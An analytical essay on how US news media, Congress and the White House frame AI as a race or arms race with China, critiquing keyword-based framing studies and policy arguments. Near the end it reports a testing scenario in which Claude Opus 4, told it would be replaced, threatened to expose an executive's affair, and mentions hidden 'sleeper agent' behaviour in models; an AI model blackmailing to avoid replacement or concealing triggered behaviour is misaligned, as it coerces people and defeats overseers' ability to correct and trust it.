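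In their written summary, Imbrie and colleagues name Seeking Alpha among the four sources with the most competition articles, but their table lists 32 for it, fewer than for CNN, the *Times* or TheStreet.com. Seeking Alpha belongs on the list for the gold-rush frame.

Excluding press releases wouldn't remove company publicity from the news, either. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 percent of the AI articles in six British outlets over eight months focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The share may differ in American papers, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

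### Google against Amazon, America against China

The competition frame covers companies as well as states, as it did in CSET's *Mainframes*. The word list can't separate the two kinds of rivalry, since "battle", "rivalry" and "competition" fit Google and Amazon as well as they fit America and China. Company news, such as a bidding war for engineers, therefore adds noise to any estimate of how often people describe AI as a contest between nations.

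Publicists use race language for even smaller contests. PR Newswire's *Global State of the Press Release Report* (2025) describes North America as lagging "in the AI race" because fewer of its publicists use AI to write press releases.

Imbrie and colleagues give one figure that bears on how much of the competition frame is about companies, but they describe it in two ways. In the text, AI companies such as Google and Amazon appear in 36 percent of the articles that contain the frame. In the table, 35.9 percent is their share of all mentions of organisations in those articles. These are different quantities. If each article named one AI company, one university and one government department, AI companies would make up a third of the mentions but appear in every article.

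The table is probably right. Its column for the competition frame adds up to 97.8 percent, and the remainder is entities that turned out not to be organisations, which suggests the figures are shares of a single total. Shares of articles would add up to much more than 100 percent, because one article can name several kinds of organisation. AI companies therefore probably appear in more than 36 percent of competition articles, but the published figures don't show how many more.

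Other companies make up a further 20 percent of the mentions, US government bodies 17 percent and foreign governments 1.4 percent. A story on the rivalry with China may name Google, Microsoft and Amazon as America's contestants, and "China" itself may not count as an organisation because it is a country, so these shares don't prove that most of the articles are about business. Competition articles mention Donald Trump more often than any other person. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that later researchers separate rivalry between states from competition over talent. Without that split, the 1.4 percent is best treated as an upper limit on the state-rivalry articles that the search found, and the arms-race articles must be fewer still.

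### What the database leaves out

The search does not cover the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *MIT Technology Review* or The Verge, because LexisNexis did not carry them. The *Journal*'s 2018 headline "The New Arms Race in AI" was one of those that prompted CSET's first study, but it is missing from this one. Leaving out two of America's leading newspapers for business and politics is a serious gap in a study of how the press writes about national competition. If the two papers used the frame about as often as the *Times*, adding them would raise the overall rate a little.

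The contents of such databases also change over time. Karstens, Soules and Dietrich (2023), in *On the Replicability of Data Collection Using Online News Databases*, repeated identical searches on Factiva and Nexis Uni between February and October 2019. The number of results usually moved by less than 1 percent from week to week, but the number of Associated Press stories returned by Factiva once nearly doubled. Sources also disappear without notice when contracts end.

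CSET did not adjust for this, and a small shift in the mix of sources would be enough to create a trend. At the rates above, the competition frame appears about 0.9 percent of the time in press releases and about 1.7 percent of the time elsewhere. If the press-release share of the corpus grew from 30 to 50 percent, the overall rate would fall from about 1.5 to 1.3 percent even if the rates within each group stayed the same. Imbrie and colleagues say that their main conclusions survive when they leave out sources that appear only in 2020. That helps, but the check doesn't account for sources that grew or shrank.

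### Three peaks in one year

The competition, killer-robots and world-without-work frames all had their highest share in 2015. Imbrie and colleagues link the killer-robots peak to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which was active in the media that year, and a smaller rise in 2017 to *Slaughterbots*, a viral short film about autonomous weapons. Elon Musk, who signed the 2015 open letter on such weapons, is the person mentioned most in killer-robots articles.

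Articles that quoted the letter could have raised the competition and killer-robots counts at the same time, but the letter would not explain the peak for jobs. That three such different subjects peaked together suggests the same dilution as in the three outlets, with a growing number of articles mentioning AI only in passing. The later peak of the gold-rush frame also fits this explanation, since product announcements would probably use that frame.

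### Did the general press converge?

Imbrie and colleagues conclude that outlets for general audiences "appear to have converged around the Competition frame", while specialist outlets like Defense One and *Foreign Affairs* grew more varied. They suggest that a harder tone in foreign-policy circles between 2012 and 2015 may have spread more widely. They also worry that coverage dominated by competition could undermine international work on AI safety and standards.

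The evidence for convergence is thin. The wider search itself found that the competition share peaked in 2015, fell, and then levelled out. A rough check using the published totals also shows little change from the years before 2020 to 2020. Competition articles went from 1.4 percent of those mentioning AI (974 of about 70,000) to 1.3 percent, and competition went from 47 to 50 percent of frame occurrences. In the earlier study, CSET concluded from the same 2015 peak and decline that reporting had become more diverse.

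The counts by outlet fit the claim even less well. Eight of the listed sources are general news outlets: the *Times*, CNN, CNN International, *U.S. News & World Report*, Fox News, the *Boston Globe*, the *Christian Science Monitor* and Slate. Competition accounts for 37 percent of the frames found in them, compared with 55 percent in the three press-release services. In five of the eight, another frame was more common. The *Times* had 121 articles on killer robots and 105 on competition, and Fox News had more on job losses than on competition. Competition ranks first when all the sources are combined largely because of press-release services and business sites.

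The specialist press and the general press also peaked in the same year, 2015. If the tone had spread outwards from specialists, the specialist press should have peaked first. The two corpora can't be compared directly anyway, because human readers labelled one and a keyword search labelled the other.

The comparison with killer robots is more reliable, because the decline in that frame is too large to be an accident of wording. In 2015 the killer-robot frame was almost as common as the competition frame. By 2020 there were more than seven articles about competition for each one about killer robots, so journalists and publicists who still wrote about AI in threatening terms had largely stopped writing about the weapons themselves.

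## News coverage since ChatGPT

CSET's counts stop in 2020. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, news about AI grew so fast that the earlier shares are a poor guide to coverage today. Researchers have since analysed well over a million articles, but apparently nobody has published a direct measure of how often journalists describe AI as a contest between states, though most have measured something similar.

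### Danger rose, war didn't

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied news coverage from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India, and extracted the 49,120 sentences that mention it. They report a tenfold rise in attention in their abstract, but their monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. The true increase may be smaller still, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

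Ryazanov and colleagues used frame semantics, in which "frame" has a narrower meaning than it did for Entman. A semantic frame is a type of situation with a set of roles, and linguists have catalogued hundreds of these frames in a database called FrameNet. Software looks for words that evoke a situation and then fills in the roles. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" evokes the Warning frame, the artists are the Speaker, and the use of AI-generated images is the Topic. The software produced 420,155 labels, and the researchers compared how often each kind of label appeared before and after ChatGPT's launch.

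These labels describe the situation in a sentence, and a rivalry can easily go unlabeled. The researchers illustrate the Statement frame with a sentence about Google's chief executive issuing a "code red" over the threat from ChatGPT. Most readers would see two companies competing, but the label is Statement because the sentence begins with the *New York Times* reporting it.

The table converts their counts into rates.

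| Semantic frame | Before launch, per 10,000 labels | After launch | Chance of a difference this large if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7.6 | 22.8 | below 0.001% |
| Risky situation | 23.7 | 44.3 | below 0.001% |
| Hostile encounter | 12.3 | 16.1 | 5% |
| Weapon | 11.2 | 11.4 | 95% |
| Military | 5.7 | 4.0 | 10% |

Warnings tripled, while talk of weapons stayed flat and talk of the military, if anything, fell. "Hostile encounter", which covers words like "battle" and "war", is the closest of these to the competition frame. It rose by about a third, but that could just about be chance, and it would also include a battle between Google and Microsoft. FrameNet also has an entry called Competition, so the software may well have labelled sentences with it. Ryazanov and colleagues published figures only for the most common frames and those tied to danger, but they offer to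 share their data, so somebody could easily check.

For the same study, two annotators read 400 sentences containing danger-related frames, half from before the launch and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 percent according to one annotator, and from 31 to 67.5 percent according to the other. Crime and cheating accounted for part of the rise, and vague references to "AI risks" for more of it. Sentences about military AI that took no clear position fell from 14 to 3 according to one annotator, and from 12 to 4 according to the other. So the alarm of early 2023 was mostly about AI itself and the people who misuse it, and much less about a rival state.

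The finding applies only to the sites searched and to coverage up to May 2023. The search excluded sites that require a subscription, such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which probably carry more foreign-policy coverage.

### Rivalry filed under something else

Other researchers have used categories closer to Entman's, but they have mostly put national security and rivalry between states inside larger categories.

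*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* that mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph. They date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded the articles. About 10 percent, or around 21 articles, mentioned AI contributing to crime, war or security problems, a category that would have included a story about fraudsters as well as one about the Chinese army. Vicsek and colleagues report no category for competition.

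In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker coded Swiss, German, British and American news from November 2020 to November 2022 using six broad frames. One of the two most common frames, "economic consequences", included both dependence on China and job losses, so its frequency doesn't show how much of the coverage was about rivalry with China.

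The same problem affects the largest corpus from after the launch, where national competition in AI shares a frame with jobs, automation and markets. *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) covers 1,116,091 articles from November 2022 to June 2026, collected using GDELT, a free database that monitors news around the world. Each article had to mention generative AI and show some sign of being about policy. Software tested the articles for six frames, counting a frame if the article contained a word from that frame's list and a numerical summary of the article's wording also leaned towards the frame. About 41 percent of the articles had at least one frame.

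*Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission and the European Parliament, analyses 293,729 mainstream articles from around the world, published between January 2022 and July 2025. Each had a term such as "generative AI" in its title or roughly its first 300 characters. Software labelled the articles using 14 general frames, and the economic and policy frames were among the most common. One of the 14, "security and defence", covers worries about data protection and unreliable information as well as armies, so a story about a chatbot leaking customers' records would probably count. This frame was the most prominent in a separate set of 4,813 articles from outlets that fact-checkers or the EU's diplomatic service had linked to disinformation. The text gives no percentage for it in either set.

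Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues used software to group the mainstream articles from the busiest months by subject. Eight of the subjects listed from January 2023 to October 2024 describe a rivalry of some kind, and seven of those rivalries seem to be between American companies, such as Microsoft and Google. The eighth subject is the Chinese firm Alibaba launching a model to rival American ones. This is a rough tally of machine-written summaries, but it suggests that in the first two years after ChatGPT, a reader who came across an "AI race" was usually reading about companies.

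*A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) set no categories for individual frames in advance. Graves-Sandriman read 20 British articles on generative AI closely, noted their themes, and then searched all 240 articles in her sample, from March to December 2023, for words belonging to each theme. She checked the hits by hand and removed those that were negated or referred to something else, a step that CSET doesn't report taking. Words presenting AI as revolutionary appeared in 63.8 percent of the articles, words about misinformation in 21.3 percent, and words about an existential threat in 12.1 percent. No frame about a race or national security emerged.

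That is weak evidence that the frame was absent. If 7 percent of the articles had used a competition frame, a random sample of 20 would have included none of them nearly one time in four. Even if Graves-Sandriman had spotted the theme, she would have counted it as a frame only if it appeared in more than 10 percent of articles. Her four categories also cover what a technology is like, how new it is, how people use it and whether it is good, and none of them obviously includes which country builds it.

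Studies that use software to find themes can miss the race framing too. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, and *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covers 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after the launch. Their main themes include education, work, healthcare and the stock market, and none is geopolitical. But this software groups texts by shared vocabulary and usually reports the biggest groups, so language about an AI race scattered through stories about chips, shares and chatbots would probably not form its own group.

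### Differences between countries and newspapers

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that centre-right outlets leaned towards "competitiveness and national leadership" while left-leaning ones wrote more about fairness. Its source for this is a comparison of the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, neither of which is centre-right, so the claim needs checking against that study.

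*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and finds that outlets in different countries emphasise different risks. Left- and right-leaning American outlets also differ, and both use politicised language. Because the study sorts articles by the risks they report, it should capture an article arguing that a race with China makes AI less safe, but might miss one urging America to win the race. It will therefore tend to undercount coverage that favours the arms-race framing.

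Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons can be hard to classify. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, which found such comparisons in all three. The university presents them as signs of existential fear, but a journalist can also use the bomb to mean a weapon that one's own side must build first. The summary gives no figure for either use.

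### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, its chatbot matched OpenAI's recent models for a fraction of the cost and hardware. If journalists use the competition frame in response to events, the frame's share of AI coverage should have jumped within weeks.

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's release "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The New York Sun's *DeepSeek* used the phrase in an editorial headline, above a line about what "the Chinese Communists" had achieved. The Columbia Journalism Review judged that much of the coverage viewed the story in geopolitical terms, and a researcher warned in Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* (2025) that such metaphors can raise fears beyond what the evidence warrants. These are informed impressions,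 since nobody appears to have counted how many DeepSeek stories used "Sputnik moment".

The monthly figures from Couaran and colleagues show a much smaller effect. Their frame for competition and jobs was 0.257 in December 2024, 0.260 in January 2025, 0.295 in February and 0.192 in March. The table gives no units, so only the changes are informative. The February figure is about 15 percent above December's but well below the 0.543 reached in January 2024. The International Monetary Fund warned that month that AI would affect almost 40 percent of jobs, which may explain the higher figure. The measure can change sharply, since the regulation frame nearly doubled between December 2024 and January 2025.

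The press may have reacted strongly to DeepSeek even though the measured change was small. A surge in talk of China could be hidden by a fall in talk of jobs, because both count toward the same frame, and a story about DeepSeek's effect on share prices would be in the corpus only if it also touched on policy. Coverage probably did become more geopolitical in opinion pages and prominent stories, but it probably changed little across most online articles.

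The press had covered Chinese technology this way before. In *Frame Analysis of Chinese Science and Technology Coverage in Mainstream American Newspapers*, Yang and Zhang examined reports on nine Chinese scientific and technical subjects in three leading American newspapers from 2008 to 2024. They concluded that the newspapers organised these reports more around politics, economics and society than around the science.

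Comparisons of Chinese and Western coverage of DeepSeek have mostly measured sentiment. Chinese outlets were more positive and emphasised innovation, self-reliance and global leadership. Negative Western coverage focused on market disruption, geopolitical tension and security risks. This difference in tone can't be used to work out what share of articles framed AI as a competition or as a national-security issue.

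Chinese state media also treated the Sputnik label differently. For *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor* in China Daily, Zhou (2025) asked DeepSeek's model about the comparison. Its answer included advice not to be swayed by labels, but also a claim that CSET's annotators would surely have marked as competition, that China had gone from "follower" to "parallel runner" and led in some areas. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) opens with a list of Chinese breakthroughs, including hypersonic systems, and dismisses the label as a product of a Cold War mentality.

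Graphika, a company that tracks online influence campaigns, reported that Chinese state-linked and pro-China accounts were spreading claims that DeepSeek's model threatened American dominance in the AI race. Chinese outlets seem to have objected more to the Cold War comparison than to the idea that China was winning. A keyword search for "Sputnik" would miss this by counting the New York Sun, China Daily and People's Daily pieces as three uses of the same frame.

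### Extending the 2012 to 2020 series

Nobody appears to have extended CSET's series past 2020. The dataset from Couaran and colleagues is the closest substitute, but it starts in November 2022, covers only policy-related articles about generative AI, and groups competition with jobs.

Getting the articles to rerun CSET's keyword search would be harder than rewriting the code, which a programmer could do in a day even without the original. Whoever reruns it would need a licence for the same LexisNexis feed and the same filters for language, type of source and rank. They would also have to download the articles from 2012 to 2020 again, so that a change in the database's sources didn't look like a change in the news.

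It would be easier to start from the work of Couaran and colleagues, who have published their code and word lists. A researcher could split their mixed frame into one list for jobs and one for national competition, then repeat both tests. Their dataset contains links and scores but no article text, so applying CSET's 20-character rule would mean downloading up to a million web pages, many of which will have disappeared.

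CSET's word list needs changing, partly because writers no longer always say "AI". The Sun's headline "DeepSeek: The New Sputnik Moment" fails CSET's test because it contains neither "AI" nor "artificial intelligence". Ryazanov and colleagues found that 209 of their 6,055 articles mentioned ChatGPT but not AI. A new list would have to include the names of the main models, as well as "chatbot" and "large language model".

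The phrase "arms race" has also become a less reliable sign of rivalry between states. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention*, a 2024 guide for reporters, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* headline, "How Apple Fell Behind in the AI Arms Race", from an article that discusses the phone assistant Siri. The article would easily pass CSET's test. Company stories like this were already a problem before 2020, but there are now far more of them, so a rising count could reflect only an increase in company news. The new search should record separately whether China, the United States or another state appears near the phrase. Somebody would still have to read a sample, because an article can mention China without describing it as a rival. Zai and colleagues found that software overestimated the role of politicians in AI news for a similar reason, since politicians can be named in an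 article without speaking in it.

Ordinary words such as "battle" and "competition" produce more false hits as articles mention AI more often. In the data from Ryazanov and colleagues, the average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after, so an unrelated "battle" had about a third more chances to fall within 20 characters of a mention. The measured share could rise by a similar proportion even if journalists wrote about rivalry no more often than before. It would be sensible to drop these words or count them only when a country's name is nearby.

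There are now too many articles to read every hit, but checking a sample takes no more work than it did in 2020. Reading 400 randomly chosen hits from each year would estimate the share that actually use the framing to within about five percentage points, whether the search returned 2,000 or 200,000. Estimating how many articles the search misses takes a larger sample because misses are rarer. CSET's check of 250 articles left a range of four percentage points for the true rate of misses. With 2,000 articles and the same rate of misses, the range would narrow to about 1.4 points.

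Both the old and new lists should be run on every year from 2012 onwards. If they give similar trends up to 2020 and then diverge, the gap shows how much of the later change comes from vocabulary. Without this comparison, a higher figure for 2025 could mean that journalists had become more preoccupied with China, or only that the new list includes "DeepSeek".

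## The US Congress and White House

Journalists take much of their race language from officials. American officials leave an unusually full record, because Congress publishes transcripts of its hearings and the White House publishes its plans and orders. But nobody appears to have counted how often members of Congress or presidents call AI a race or an arms race. The evidence consists of examples, which show who uses the language and for what purpose, but not how common it is in official talk about AI.

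*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly collection of statistics about the field, comes closest to providing a total against which to measure how common the framing is in Congress. During the Congress that sat from January 2019 to January 2021, 173 pieces of legislation focused on AI or contained language about it. Committees commissioned 70 reports on AI, and the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members, published 243 that discussed or mentioned it. Searching those 486 documents for "AI race" and similar phrases would give a prevalence figure for that Congress. The report's count leaves out the abbreviation "AI", though, so the search would need a different rule to catch any lawmaker who warns of an "AI arms race" without using the full words.

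The result would also depend heavily on what counts as one text. On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, set up to study competition with the party, held a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), all five opening speakers, two members and three witnesses, treated AI as a contest with China, but none of them said "arms race". The chairman, John Moolenaar, spoke of "the space race of the 21st century" and "a new Cold War", and used none of the search terms that CSET names for its count of US news. Two Democrats, Seth Moulton and Ritchie Torres, used the phrase "arms race" later in the hearing. A search for it would match the hearing as a whole but none of the five opening statements.

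The choice of committee also affects how common the framing appears. A panel created to study rivalry with China can be expected to discuss it, so a fair count would have to include hearings on medicine, schools and chatbots for children.

### From competition to dominance

The wording of official documents has become more ambitious since 2021. In its final report that year, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China".

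In January 2025, days after returning to office, President Trump signed an order that made it policy to "sustain and enhance" America's "global AI dominance". In July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the title "Winning the Race". It opens with a quotation from Trump calling it "a national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Unchallenged dominance is a stronger aim than leadership, because it requires other countries to be well behind.

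The *AI Action Plan* opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It then says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "economic and military benefits". A nearly identical passage on the government's website for the plan reads "economic and security benefits". This small change would move the sentence into a different category in a count of military language.

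The plan compares the AI race to the space race, which America won by landing on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no such endpoint, so neither country can win in any lasting sense unless it permanently disables the other.

The race language predates Trump, and Democrats use it too. Hine and Floridi (2025), in *Winning the AI Race?*, argue that Trump's AI plan continues a strategy of American leadership pursued by several earlier administrations. They consider its culture-war material new, such as the demand for "ideologically neutral" AI. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere".

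The most military of these texts is a memo that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the defense secretary), sent to Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He uses the word "race" five times, once in the phrase "AI arms race", and writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its users intend.

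Hegseth's memo fits securitisation theory better than anything else in this record because it pairs a claim of danger with exceptional measures. He tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law, and he wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. AI suppliers must accept contracts that permit "any lawful use". Securitisation theorists usually have in mind a public or a parliament that has to be persuaded, but Hegseth was giving orders to subordinates, who had little chance to reject them.

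The memo is weaker as evidence of an arms race in the strict sense, in which a country hurries because of what a rival is building. Hegseth writes of "adversaries" and "the enemy" but never names China or any other rival state. He says the race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" from American companies. He may discuss what rivals are building in the classified annexes he mentions, but in the public text the Pentagon is mostly trying to keep up with American industry.

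### One premise, opposed policies

In January 2026 Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, told a House subcommittee that talk of having to win the AI race with China was "commonplace", and he worried that people kept saying it without a strategy. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes him and mentions a House Foreign Affairs hearing titled "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". Moore's remark is the closest thing to a measure from inside Congress of how common the framing is. He has presumably attended many hearings, but his impression could come from a few colleagues who often repeat the phrase.

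Members agree that America must beat China and disagree about almost everything that follows from it.

| Speaker | When | Policy argued for |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz, Republican | May 2025 | Lighter rules for AI developers |
| Ritchie Torres, Democrat | June 2025 | Keeping tax credits for clean energy |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, Democrat | June 2025 | Keeping foreign-born researchers and federal science grants |
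| Brett Guthrie, Republican | January 2026 | Waiving some environmental rules for mineral refineries |
| Andy Barr, Republican | early 2026 | More coal power for data centres |
| Gregory Meeks, Democrat | January 2026 | Tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China |
| Brian Mast, Republican | early 2026 | Location checks on exported chips |

Barr and Torres both cited China's construction of power plants. Barr pointed to its new coal plants and said America was "on the precipice of losing the AI race". Torres said China had added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, compared with a little over 50 in the United States, and concluded that Congress would be foolish to repeal support for solar power.

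None of these policies follows from the race alone. Each speaker also makes a claim about what is holding America back or helping China, such as slow permits, too little electricity or leaky export controls. Whether the policies would help depends on these added claims, which are the ones that evidence could settle. If permits are quick and power is short, Guthrie's waivers will do little even if the race is real. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that people use the race narrative "to unlock" policies they ought to defend on their own merits.

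People who believe the US is in an AI race with China can still disagree about whether to sell it chips. Meeks told the January hearing that the administration was "ceding our advantages in the AI race" by allowing exports of some less advanced chips. Stephan Lang, a former American diplomat, described two theories to Roll Call. One is to stop China from developing the technology, and the other is to make it depend on American products.

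Outside these disputes, people use race language as a general argument for attention and money. At a House hearing on AI and robotics in March 2026, a Scale AI executive said that "winning requires a whole-of-government approach", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Robotics Need US Strategy to Stave Off China, Industry Says* (2026). In a 2026 opening statement, Representative André Carson, a Democrat, warned that China would stop at nothing to win, and then criticised the administration's immigration policies, budget cuts and "attacks on leading AI labs".

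### Whether race talk blocks regulation

Republicans, at least, most often use the frame to argue for regulating AI companies less. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". A government gives up safety rules for speed, expecting to use its lead to impose rules later. Abiri argues that when every government does this, the lack of safety rules leaves everyone less safe.

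The article is useful because Abiri does not argue about whether the race is real. He grants that AI raises serious security problems and asks whether deregulation would help a country that wanted to win. In his account it helps only if three things are true:

- A lead won by moving fast lasts long enough to matter.
- Safety rules slow companies down substantially.
- The security gained from the lead exceeds the security lost by dropping the rules.

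Abiri thinks all three are false. As evidence that a lead doesn't last, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He says that clear rules attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. He also argues that unregulated AI would weaken security. In the near term it would help hostile states spread disinformation and break into computers, and in the medium term it could help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, he fears that rival governments would rush out systems that nobody can control.

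The evidence on how long leads last is the strongest, and Arbel and Tokson add to it. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. But Arbel and Tokson also mention technologies in which leads have lasted for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. A country might also stay four months ahead indefinitely by continuing to move fast. Abiri would then have to argue that a few months' lead isn't worth the risk, which may well be true but is harder to show than that leads disappear.

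His evidence that rules slow innovation is thinner. As he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, and car emission limits are a weak guide to the effects of AI safety tests. The witnesses at "Algorithms and Authoritarians" disagreed about this. Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suggested that safety and speed conflict. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, answered that his company had seen no trade-off so far, and that safety helps to sell AI as airbags help to sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, said "Absolutely" when Johnson asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow America down.

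American rules apply to American companies, so they remove only part of the danger that Abiri describes. If a Chinese firm publishes a model that can help design a virus, a US licensing law won't stop anyone from downloading it. Domestic rules may still be worth having, especially while the most capable models are American.

Competitiveness is also a legitimate interest, and Abiri's critics can defend it without believing in an arms race. Khawam calls the race framing "incomplete" but says "the competition itself is real". Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race altogether, accept that an American lead is worth having. They compare it with a lead in any other global industry, which governments weigh against the harms of leaving companies unregulated.

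Abiri writes that tying AI leadership to national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", but Congress has resisted it at least once. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the moratorium never became law. Supporters of limits on chip exports, which restrict what American companies may sell, also defend them almost entirely in arms-race terms. The framing therefore seems to work against domestic safety rules, though not always successfully, and in favour of trade rules.

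### The order Trump called off

In May 2026 Trump cited the AI race as a reason to stop his own administration's executive order on the most capable AI systems. He had planned to sign it at a White House ceremony on 21 May, with technology executives present. Officials had grown worried about AI that can find security holes in software, especially after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), the draft would have asked companies to voluntarily give the government their models 14 to 90 days before release, so that agencies could look for dangers to banks, utilities and security systems.

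Trump called it off hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

There were at least two other explanations. Anonymous sources told Nextgov that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. All three explanations could be true, since people lobbying against the order could have used the lead over China as their argument. But Trump gave only the China explanation in public, which suggests he expected the public to accept it.

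He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, twelve days later. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if companies agree to take part. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Like the May draft, the order rules out mandatory licensing. If the reports of the draft were accurate, the maximum review period fell from 90 days to about 30, though nobody has shown that worry about China caused the cut.

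The signed order, reprinted in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models for national security risks* (2026), contains both kinds of security language. The administration wrote of enhancing "our global AI dominance" and of refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It also wrote that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", its reason for examining American models. The race argument delayed the review and may have shortened it, but did not prevent it.

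### AI itself as the danger

Some members of Congress describe AI itself as a security threat. At the "Algorithms and Authoritarians" hearing, three of the five opening speakers raised this threat. Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the committee, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described it as humankind fighting "a rogue AI army". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI policy, said that America was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and one towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He called the second race "humanity against time".

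Clark described an experiment with Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4. Researchers had it play an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to expose the affair. Clark stressed that this was an extreme, artificial situation. Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry, and Clark said no, because American companies publish such findings. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said that a developer could hide such a "sleeper agent" in a model and that testers would find it very hard to detect, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

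Members at this hearing mostly treated fear of AI as part of the race with China rather than as a reason to slow down. Krishnamoorthi followed the film clip with a warning that China was trying to dominate human-level AI and would use it "to surveil and suppress us". Clark said that companies could manage the risk at home but "we can't manage this in China". Torres called for America to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, arguing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for everyone else.

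Others drew more cautious conclusions from the same fear. Krishnamoorthi said that nobody, American or Chinese, should release human-level AI until it was known to be safe, and promised a bill to that effect. Moulton wanted an international agreement modelled on the Geneva Conventions, but thought America had to win first because it is hard "to regulate from behind". Beall proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, unusually put the United States and China in the same position by asking whether any state, "including our own", might lose control of its AI, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

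Members of Congress have since used stronger language. At a roundtable in 2026, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked experts whether people in "this AI race" might be "engineering our own destruction", according to a news report posted by Rep. Dave Min's office. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September members of both parties were proposing AI bills as worry spread that developers could lose control of their most advanced models.

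Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, proposing in September a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. According to Common Dreams, he argued that the people building the technology admit it "could threaten the future of humanity", and his partner in the House, Greg Casar, wrote "This is an emergency". In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

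Because of that phrase, a word search would group Sanders with Hegseth, who wants the military to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. Sanders is asking for exceptional measures against a threat to survival, which is securitisation in the textbook sense. But the danger he describes is to humanity, so this isn't national-security framing as defined at the outset, despite the word "national".

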